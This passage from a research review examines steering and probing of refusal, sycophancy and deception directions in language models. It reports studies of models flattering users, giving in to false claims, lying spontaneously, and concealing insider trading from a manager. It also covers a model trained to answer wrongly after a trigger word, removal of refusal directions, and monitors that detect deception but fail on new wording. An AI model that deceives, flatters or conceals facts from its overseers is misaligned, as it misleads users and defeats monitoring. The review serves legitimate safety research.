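Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why different directions have such similar effects. For each of the 11 kinds, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. The other features were specific to some kinds, and included ones for harassment and for requests to transcribe audio.

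They conclude that the 11 directions are different combinations of a shared core of features. Steering partly supports this. For each kind, they averaged the directions of its ten highest-ranked features. Adding this average raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, much more than random features did.

The core is probably smaller than reported. The autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used for the same model has about 91 features active per token at layer 20, and the ranking considers only one token per prompt. If fewer than 1,000 features were more active on refused prompts, Joad and colleagues would have had to fill the rest of each list with equally uninformative features, and the same ones could appear in all 11 lists. The overlap among the top 20 or 50 features would be a better measure.

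A shared feature also need not match a human concept. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 name features from the prompts that activated them most. GPT-4 described one shared feature as requests with missing or external content when given prompts of all kinds, but as requests for malware and for exposing people's private details when given only prompts about crime. The feature might respond to something common to both kinds of request that has no simple name, or the labels might mostly describe whichever prompts GPT-4 was given.

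### Cones of refusal directions

Several directions can control refusal even if the model makes only one decision. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two numbers exceeds 1.5, and a harmful request has the values (1, 1). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the sum and makes refusal more likely. Removing either direction lowers the sum from 2 to 1, so the model no longer refuses. The two directions are at right angles, and every direction between them has the same effects.

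Wollschläger and colleagues call such a region a concept cone. It contains every combination of a few basic directions with weights that are zero or positive:

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, where every *λ* ≥ 0

Wollschläger and colleagues adjusted random directions step by step until adding them produced refusals, and removing them prevented refusals but left replies to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. This replaced the method of subtracting averages. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. A cone contains the weighted sums of a set of directions, excluding negative weights because they would push against refusal. The effects became less reliable as dimensions were added, though more slowly in larger Qwen models.

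Cones help explain why Joad and colleagues' directions have similar effects despite the low cosines between them, since two directions can be far apart and still raise the same sum. Because a cone alone is not evidence of separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for directions that pass their stricter test of independence, in which removing one direction leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several that affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they contribute separately.

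Even these directions could all contribute to a single decision. In a model with many other numbers in each activation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the example would nearly pass the independence test, because removing one direction leaves the number along the other unchanged. The result is good evidence for several separate signals but weaker evidence for several separate refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

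It is also unclear whether the independent directions match any human categories. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that work on harmful requests in general, so one direction might matter most for violence and another for fraud, or each might contribute equally to both. Joad and colleagues started from named kinds of refusal but compared their directions by cosine and by their effects on replies, not by the independence test. Applying that test to the directions for, say, crime and incomplete requests would show whether the two signals stay separate as the model processes a prompt.

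## Steering tests on kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model means flattering the user or agreeing with them too much. Researchers have tested it for double dissociation more directly than harm or deception, partly because its forms are easy to count separately. For example, a reply can endorse a false sum without complimenting the user, or compliment the user while correcting the sum. Steering tests suggest that models control praise separately from agreement. The evidence that they also control different kinds of agreement separately is weaker and may vary between models.

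### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a mathematics professor claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, provided that the model reliably answers 6 when nobody suggests otherwise. If the professor says 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. A reply that adds "You are brilliant" contains sycophantic praise whether or not the professor's answer is right, because simple subtraction doesn't merit the compliment.

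The researchers built such conversations, including the replies, for arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual statements. They computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference in means at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and from layer 30 the directions partly realigned. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

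For the steering test, Vennemeyer and colleagues added one direction at one layer and counted how often each behaviour occurred. They measured selectivity by dividing the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in either of the others, treating any side effect below one percentage point as one point. They counted a layer as selective if the target changed by at least 3 points and the ratio was at least 3:

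| Model | Behaviour steered | Average change in it (points) | Average largest side effect (points) | Share of layers that were selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
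| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The praise direction in Llama gave the least clean result. As a side effect, it shifted agreement by an average of 7.9 points, more than Llama's sycophantic agreement direction shifted its own target. The praise scores also come from an artificial task, in which the model had to complete "you are" with an adjective. They show that the direction makes the model describe the user in more flattering terms, but not that it makes the model offer compliments unprompted.

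The two kinds of agreement may be less separate than they look in this test. Before steering, the models accepted nearly every correct claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreeing with anything would have produced the same result. Adding it would have raised only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum, and subtracting it would have lowered only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

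Two further results count against a single agreement direction. When Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for the other two behaviours before steering, they could still change the target selectively. If both kinds of agreement had shared one direction, little would have remained to steer with. They also tested Qwen3-30B on questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, where the user suggests a secret military base. Here both kinds of agreement had room to rise:

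| Direction added | Change in sycophantic agreement (49.8% before steering) | Change in genuine agreement (6.2% before steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | +2.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Genuine agreement | +0.9 points | +2.9 points |

These effects are small, even though the steering was eight times as strong as in the main test. But each direction mostly changed its own behaviour, which a single direction for agreement would not do.

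Two directions still need not mean two kinds of agreement. Suppose that a model has one signal *a* for agreeing with the user and another signal *t*, at right angles to it, for giving a true answer. Sycophantic agreement is agreement with something false, and genuine agreement is agreement with something true. In a data set with equal numbers of true and false agreements and disagreements, the two directions would be proportional to

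sycophantic agreement: *a* − *t*

genuine agreement: *a* + *t*

and their cosine would be

(|*a*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*t*|²)

This is close to 1 in layers where the truth signal is weak and close to 0 where the two signals are equally strong, which would explain why the directions diverge in the middle layers. The two signals would also explain the selective steering. Adding *a* − *t* pushes the model towards false answers that agree with the user, so it accepts more false claims. When the user's claim is true, the pushes towards agreement and towards a false answer roughly cancel, so genuine agreement hardly changes. A model with one general agreement signal and one truth signal could therefore pass these tests. The arithmetic is the same as in Bürger and colleagues' account of affirmative and negated sentences.

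Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. Researchers could investigate this by subtracting one agreement direction from the other and comparing the result with a truth direction derived from statements that involve no user. If the two matched, a special signal for sycophantic agreement would be unnecessary.

The separation was weaker on SYCON-Bench, the hardest conversational test, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. The benchmark measures when the model first gives in and how often it changes its position. Steering Qwen3-30B with the sycophantic agreement direction made it give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of position changes by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10, respectively), and neither affected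 praise.

Developers who steer against sycophancy usually use a coarser contrast, which can also suppress correct agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed a direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from replies that agreed with the user and replies that disagreed. He classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with users on both sides, such as those who preferred cats to dogs and those who preferred dogs to cats. Steering towards disagreement reduced agreement on these topics by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The prompt in this test asked the model to chat like a friend. With a neutral prompt, weaker steering cut agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%.

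Buchan also found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different dimensions, although the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. However, most of the topics he used for sycophantic agreement were matters of taste, so the difference could reflect whether the topic was opinion or fact rather than whether the agreement was sycophantic or honest.

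### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim (for example, that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria), the assistant corrects it, and the user replies with a phrase like "That's not correct." The model is sycophantic if it accepts that the user was right. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back in the same way. The model is sycophantic if it adopts the user's opinion.

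Another model wrote the opening exchanges, and Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote their own final replies. For each model and subtype, Baez and colleagues kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations. They then tested whether probes and steering vectors from one subtype worked on the other:

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the factual probe on facts / on opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
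| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinions / on facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Change in factual sycophancy from the factual / opinion vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy from the opinion / factual vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |

When probes trained on one subtype were tested on the other, their scores fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama. In Gemma, either steering vector worked about equally well on both subtypes, while in Llama each subtype responded much more to its own vector. Baez and colleagues conclude that the two subtypes have closely aligned representations in Gemma and more distinct ones in Llama.

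Although the two kinds of sycophancy shared a direction, Gemma gave in on 74% of the factual conversations and 26% of the opinion conversations in the full set, before the researchers balanced it. Llama's rates were closer together, at 34% and 44%.

The difference between the models could matter in practice. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with one vector combining both subtypes, the lowest rates they reached without spoiling too many replies were 11% for factual and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With a separate vector and strength for each subtype, they reached 9% and 7%. Some gain was to be expected because two adjustable strengths allow more settings than one, and one of those settings probably comes close to the combined vector. The drop from 14% to 7% is therefore more convincing than the drop from 11% to 9%, which is about two conversations in a test set of 100. Pairing the combined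 vector with a random second vector would show how much of the gain comes from having a second strength to adjust.

If the results hold, the number of representations behind a human category can differ between models, so a developer could not assume that a vector or monitor design that works on one model will work on another. Ying and colleagues found a similar difference between models, with post-training separating sycophantic lies from other falsehoods more robustly in Llama than in Qwen.

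But Baez and colleagues warn that their data sets probably still contain cues unrelated to sycophancy. They checked this with a classifier that saw only the words of the replies:

| Replies | Text classifier | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the probes barely outperformed the text classifier. The published examples suggest this is because Gemma uses similar phrases for facts and opinions. When it gives in, it writes "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" about the Nile and "You're right to push back" about museums. When it holds its position, it begins with "Okay, I understand you disagree" both after a factual claim about Christian teaching and after an opinion about mathematics. A probe that had learned these phrases would transfer well between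 facts and opinions even if the model represented the two kinds of sycophancy separately.

The steering results for Gemma have a similar weakness, because a vector that promotes "You're right" would raise both rates. Such a vector might act only on the opening words, after separate processes had led the model to give in, so a common control for giving in need not be a shared representation of sycophancy.

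Wording could also explain the poor transfer in Llama. If Llama uses different phrases when it gives in on facts than when it gives in on opinions, probes could learn those phrases and miss a signal that both subtypes share. A combined probe reached 0.92 on each subtype, which is consistent with either one shared signal or a sum of two separate ones. Baez and colleagues suggest that spurious features may explain why the factual vector had only a modest effect on factual sycophancy. If the vector partly measures something else, that alone would give it a low cosine with the opinion vector.

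Each model wrote its own replies, so the comparison mixes differences in wording with differences in representation. Having both models read the same conversations would separate the two. Another useful check would be to train the text classifier on factual replies and test it on opinions. If it transferred as well as the probes did, wording alone could explain the probes' success.

Baez and colleagues measured the cosine at the layer where steering worked best, which was layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two agreement directions ranged from 0.99 to 0.07 depending on the layer, so Gemma and Llama could both separate the two subtypes, but at different layers. The contrast between Gemma and Llama is large and appears in both the probe and the steering tests. This is good evidence that the same procedure can give different results in different models,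 but weaker evidence that the models differ in how many representations of sycophancy they have.

A model can also have both a common signal and distinct ones. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished the three conditions perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model reading only the replies identified the condition 58% of the time. Yet all three shared a dominant sycophancy direction and differed only along dimensions with less variation. The probes may have partly detected the prompts, although they still reached 96.7% when the situation alone created the pressure to agree. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the situations might explain that result. They did not test whether steering can turn one kind of sycophancy into another.

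### Whether praise and agreement were ever one category

In ordinary English, sycophancy means flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) lists definitions from five dictionaries, which all describe flattery or insincere praise and don't mention agreement. AI researchers more often use the word for models that give in to a user's factual errors. Of the 70 papers reviewed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 44 cover this behavior and only 12 cover explicit praise.

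Calling all such behaviours "sycophancy" can produce contradictory rankings. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual challenges, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

People seem to associate agreement with flattery. When Rehani and colleagues asked participants to rate chatbot conversations, ratings of uncritical agreement correlated with ratings of obsequiousness, which includes flattery, at 0.61 in the first sample and 0.49 in the second. In the second sample, a model with three related factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) fitted better than a model with one. However, the chatbots had instructions either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user, which could have produced much of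 the correlation.

Excessive praise and factual agreement also tend to appear in different settings. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry. Whether praise is excessive depends on the user as well as the words, since a compliment for simple arithmetic may suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. A score that accounted for the user's expected ability and the quality of their contribution matched human judgements better (AUROC 0.919) than the amount of praise alone (0.851). The earlier steering experiments did not include warranted praise, so their praise direction may represent praise in general.

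The separation of praise from agreement therefore mostly shows that researchers use one English word for two behaviours. Calling someone brilliant and giving 5 as the answer to a sum require different words and different information, and a model could probably control the two behaviours in many such pairs separately. Praise and agreement would form a single category inside the model if they had a common cause, such as a signal for pleasing the user that made both more likely. The 2025 experiments were poorly suited to finding such a cause because the researchers inserted praise into the replies independently of agreement. A better test would use replies the model wrote itself and check whether a signal present before the reply predicts both behaviours.

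Sycophantic agreement may be part of a broader tendency to adopt answers suggested in context. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main data, genuine agreement covered only answers the model already knew, so the model never had to change its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) also tested questions that models initially got wrong, with a user or a reliable source suggesting the correct answer. Across right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. In a separate test with false claims, telling the models that the user would not see their answers made little difference, which is evidence that they were not mainly seeking approval.

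Shapira and colleagues then removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell and other abilities remained largely intact, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Some of these weights therefore seem to support both giving in to a user's unsupported claim and learning from good evidence.

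## Directions that detect deception without controlling it

Steering along sycophancy directions changed how often models agreed with users or praised them. Steering along deception directions has had more mixed results. Some of these directions separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly, but adding or subtracting them does not change whether the model lies. Such a direction may still be useful in a monitor, but it is weak evidence that the model uses a representation of deception to produce its answers.

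### Why a readable direction may not affect behaviour

A direction may track a by-product that has little effect on the model's answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the difference between the groups' mean activations made the model refuse even less often. Galeone and colleagues think this direction captured differences in prompt structure. For output format, however, they found one direction that both detected whether the model would wrap its data in a code block and stopped it from doing so. They built it from the output weights for the two possible opening tokens, so it acted directly on the choice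 between them.

A direction can also detect deception by adding up signals for separate causes, as a pooled probe may do. Suppose a model has one signal for an instruction to lie and another for a truth that would have bad consequences, and it lies if either signal reaches 1. The direction (1, 1) adds the two signals, so it detects both kinds of lie. But adding a vector of length 1 along this direction, which is as far as a lie normally moves the activation, raises each signal to only about 0.7, so the model stays honest. A long enough vector would push both signals past 1 together, which might never happen in ordinary text and could produce nonsense. Ying and colleagues considered a similar explanation for why their general truth direction did not make a model's answers more accurate.

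Other directions may reflect a decision that the model has already carried out. If a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but writes "Sydney" to mislead the user, its activations at the next few tokens may encode the conflict between the two answers. A probe could detect that conflict perfectly, but changing those activations would not alter the word "Sydney" because the model has already written it.

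In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the moment when a model decides to deceive. They studied four reasoning models in tasks such as bluffing at cards and selling used cars, where lying was advantageous but no prompt asked for it. They cut off the model's written reasoning after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it ended in deception. In 16% to 58% of deceptive cases, depending on the model, at least one sentence raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points. The first such sentence came on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

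Merrill and Srivastava intervened at that sentence by replacing the outputs of at most 8.3% of attention heads with outputs from an honest continuation. This cut the average token probability of the deceptive sentence by 45% to 75%. Steering one model along a related direction for only 50 tokens reduced deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. A direction that fails to control deception when researchers add it later might therefore have worked if they had added it earlier.

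### A lie detector that did not produce lies

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, built a deception detector that works across model families and then tried to make a model lie. Three models from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, answered questions about 24 facts, both directly and in a fiction game that called for a wrong answer. Activations from different families are not directly comparable, so Nyoma replaced each one with its cosine similarities to the same model's activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on these 48 numbers in one model separated lies from honest answers in another with an average AUROC of 0.93.

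For the steering test, Nyoma computed the difference in means between lies and honest answers in the smallest Qwen model, then added this direction while the model answered eight questions it normally gets right. Nyoma first counted any answer that lacked the correct word as a success, and all eight answers passed. But the answers, such as "Harmony" instead of Mercury and "Snowfall" instead of Everest, were not believable lies. Any vector strong enough to disrupt the model's text could pass this test, whatever the vector represents.

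A stricter measure required a specific, plausible false answer, and none of the eight passed at any layer or strength. At moderate strength, the model became unsure instead of deceptive. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying did not make it tell the truth in any of eight cases.

Nyoma concludes that deception in these models can be detected but not controlled. However, Nyoma did not steer with the detector that scored 0.93, which used the 48 similarities instead of the activations themselves. The steering test also covered only eight facts. A method that worked 30% of the time would fail on all eight about 6% of the time, although Nyoma did try several layers and steering strengths.

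The direction may also represent fiction more than deception, because the lies came from a fiction game and the honest answers from plain questions. Nyoma also describes the steered text as fiction-like. If so, the direction controlled fiction-like style rather than deception. However, the probes still averaged 0.82 when Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of prompting the lie, switching between the fiction game and a bluffing game in either direction. A steering direction from the bluffing game did no better than the first one.

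In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Nyoma trained the small model GPT-2 to answer wrongly after a trigger word, then steered it towards honesty. The average number of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20. This effect is modest, but it suggests that the failure in Qwen may not generalize to every model or every way of producing a lie.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception in a larger model

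In Llama-3.1-70B, deception directions did change what the model wrote. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave the model a role and a fact, then asked about the fact. In the instructed setting, Luikham told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit information. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt included a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. For example, one prompt has the model compile safety logs for a factory that will face heavy fines if it reports a worker's injury.

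Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception had 0.918 on spontaneous deception. The difference was larger when the probe also classified the type of deception. The probe trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, and it classified most of the rest as honest. The probe trained on spontaneous examples identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

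For steering, Luikham computed separate directions for fabrication and omission at the last token of the prompt. Another language model rated the replies for each type of deception from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Steering | Unsteered score | Score with the instructed direction | Score with the spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to fabricate | Added | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Reason to fabricate | Subtracted | 6 | 1 | 4 |
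| Reason to omit | Added | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| Reason to omit | Subtracted | 50 | 17 | 14 |
| Instruction to be honest (fabrication score) | Added | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| Instruction to fabricate | Subtracted | 93 | 7 | 38 |
| Instruction to be honest (omission score) | Added | 1 | 82 | 81 |
| Instruction to omit | Subtracted | 80 | 14 | 40 |

Random directions had much smaller effects. The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham also analyzed those cases separately. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

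Steering generally worked better with the instructed directions, but they may not capture deception better. They come from contrasting prompts that ask for deception with prompts that ask for honesty, so adding one may have much the same effect as telling the model to fabricate, and subtracting one may have much the same effect as telling it to be honest. The spontaneous directions are better evidence of a shared control because they come from prompts without such instructions. Subtracting them roughly halved instructed omission and reduced instructed fabrication by more than half.

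These results cannot show that the fabrication and omission directions each affect only their own type of deception, because the table does not report either direction's effect on the other type.

Luikham also found that deception was easier to detect from the tokens of the reply than from the last token of the prompt, but that the prompt token gave better steering vectors. A probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.98 on the reply tokens and only 0.60 on the prompt token. Subtracting the spontaneous omission direction computed at the prompt token reduced the omission score from 50 to 14, whereas the score was 55 after subtracting the direction computed from the reply. We would expect this if activations during the reply partly reflect what the model has already written.

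### Truth signals under an instruction to deceive

Instructions to deceive substantially change a model's activations, but some of that change may not affect its answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models label statements true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive instruction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 97% to 10%. Probes could still predict the model's answer under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14 of 32.

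Long and colleagues then compared average sparse autoencoder features between conditions. The averages for the truthful and neutral conditions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities above 0.95 at every layer, but those for the truthful and deceptive conditions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. Some features were active mainly under one instruction. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction, and one at layer 32 was strongly active under the deceptive instruction.

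Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps its information about the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. The probe results fit this explanation but do not establish it. When a model answers every statement wrongly, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could predict the answer by detecting either whether the statement is true or what the model is about to say. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the model. The features that changed might reverse the answer, or they might only reflect the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

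In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 9B uses the general truth direction described by Bürger and colleagues when it is instructed to deceive. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed 18% of the model's answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction into features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction changed only about 6% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly for both alignment and estimated influence on the answer changed 12%, and removing 16 random features changed less than 1%. The direction therefore combines features that the model uses with others that mainly affect the probe.

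Removing the influential features lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33% instead of making it more honest. Accuracy fell because nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False". The imbalance is partly due to the model having originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. But 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" ones, so the features seem to promote the answer "True". They may control the choice of word more than the judgement, like the refusal direction that favoured the word "No".

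### Deceptive output without a deceptive mechanism

Steering may also fail because the replies researchers label deceptive did not come from a process of deceiving. Shkolnikov tested several such processes in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B by measuring the probability of each possible answer, without using directions.

In a guessing game, Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same activations, so differences between later answers could not come from different secret choices. When asked what they had chosen, the models spread their answers over the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. If a model in the first version had changed its answer from 3 to 7, it would have seemed to be lying about its choice, even though it had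 not made one.

Random sampling can also produce a false answer even when the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Shkolnikov asked the models to count entries in an equipment log. When the sampling settings left the wrong answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the correct answer had a higher probability.

In the stock-trading task, the model plays a system that has traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had non-public information. The two tasks together give these results:

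| Proposed mechanism | Found? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A secret choice made before the question | No | Later answers were spread over all ten options |
| Sensitivity to what the recipient knows | Yes | Concealment was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen if Amy did not know about the tip |
| Pursuit of the profit goal in the prompt | No | The goal increased concealment even when concealment would lose money |
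| Sensitivity to the payoff | Unresolved | The models failed checks of whether they had understood the payoff |
| A strategy that originated in the model | Unresolved | Any strategy missing from the prompt could have come from training |

The effect of Amy's knowledge is the best evidence of a deceptive mechanism, because a report can mislead her only if she does not already know the truth. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was framed positively, and 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. A follow-up experiment could not confirm that the models were responding to a possible change in Amy's beliefs.

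Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave only a goal and a reason to conceal the tip with one that also explained a strategy for concealing it. Adding the strategy raised concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

Researchers could test deception directions in a similar way. If a direction represents an attempt to mislead, its score should be higher when Amy does not know about the tip than when she does, with the trade and the question unchanged. If it represents only false statements, its score need not depend on what she knows.

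### Model size and steering strength

Steering failed in Nyoma's 1.5-billion-parameter model and worked in Luikham's 70-billion-parameter model, so size may explain the difference. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested a model between those sizes, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their best deception probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on one set of new scenarios but only 0.71 on a role-playing set. Adding a deception direction made the model more likely to judge an honest transcript deceptive, especially when the transcript resembled the training data. It hardly changed the replies the model wrote, whose average deception rating moved by at most 1.4 points on a scale of 1 to 10.

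This direction therefore affects how the model judges text more than what it writes. However, Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with directions from a single token, while Luikham got the best results with the direction from the last prompt token. This difference in method cannot fully explain why their results differ, because even the instructed direction from the reply raised the fabrication score in Luikham's model from 6 to 41.

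Model size alone does not explain the results either. Researchers have steered refusal in a model with 1.8 billion parameters and sycophancy in one with 4 billion. Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B resisted an intervention that made the 2B version refuse more questions about invented things. Applying one method to several sizes of the same model would separate the effect of size from the other differences between these studies.

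A direction may also fail to control deception because the steering is too weak. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering by up to 8.6% of an activation's typical length had no consistent effect. The unsteered model never told the truth in that test, so the test could have detected only an increase in truthfulness.

Strong steering can also make a method look more successful than it is. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), steering an agent towards honesty worked best at a strength of 2.0. At 2.5, dishonest outcomes fell further, but invalid ones increased. Counting only dishonest outcomes would have made 2.5 look better. Nyoma's first measure had a similar flaw, because it counted nonsense as lies. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) suggests steering fewer layers, trying smaller steps in strength and discarding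 garbled replies before concluding that a direction has no causal effect.

### Whether control is the proper test

The case for requiring control is that a model can contain information it never uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that both reading a direction and steering with it is a stricter test than doing either alone. A signal with no effect on the model's behaviour is poor evidence that the model itself uses deception as a category. A signal the model needs in order to deceive would also be more dependable for monitoring, because further training that removed it should stop the deception too, whereas a by-product could be removed while the deception continued.

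Steering is an imperfect test of what a direction represents. It may fail because the layer, token or strength was wrong, or succeed because it promotes certain words or acts like an instruction. Galeone and colleagues' refusal direction influenced whether the model refused questions about invented things, but it separated invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Directions that barely steered the model would have made a much better monitor.

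A direction can be useful for monitoring deception without controlling it, as long as its correlation with deception holds on new material. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from an AUROC of 0.96 to nearly 0, although transfer between Qwen and SmolLM survived. Nyoma could not tell whether the original probe had relied on length or the padding had disturbed Phi-3. Either way, a change unrelated to deception made the detector fail on Phi-3. Testing a monitor on replies with different wording, lengths and settings is therefore more informative than testing whether its direction can steer the model.

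Developers also need another way to respond to an alarm when a monitor cannot correct the model. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the directions of hallucination probes corrected none of the errors, and recommends measures such as declining to answer or looking up the facts. These measures can work even if the signal only reflects what the model has already written, as long as the monitor checks the reply before the user sees it. If an agent sends messages or makes trades, such a signal could come after the agent has acted. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* found that activations before an agent's decision predicted later deception, but only in one model family and in controlled tasks.

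## Features found without human labels, and traits that cut across safety categories

Most of the tests so far started with a human category, such as deception, and looked for a direction to match it. Such tests can confirm or split the category, but they cannot reveal a grouping that nobody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders can, because they find features without labels. Narrow training can also reveal such groupings. If training a model on one fault changes several other behaviours too, the model probably represents them together.

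### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation *x* as a sum of directions from its dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ, where every *a* ≥ 0

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

(squared error of the approximation) + *λ* × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

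The second term penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Some autoencoders limit the number of active features instead.

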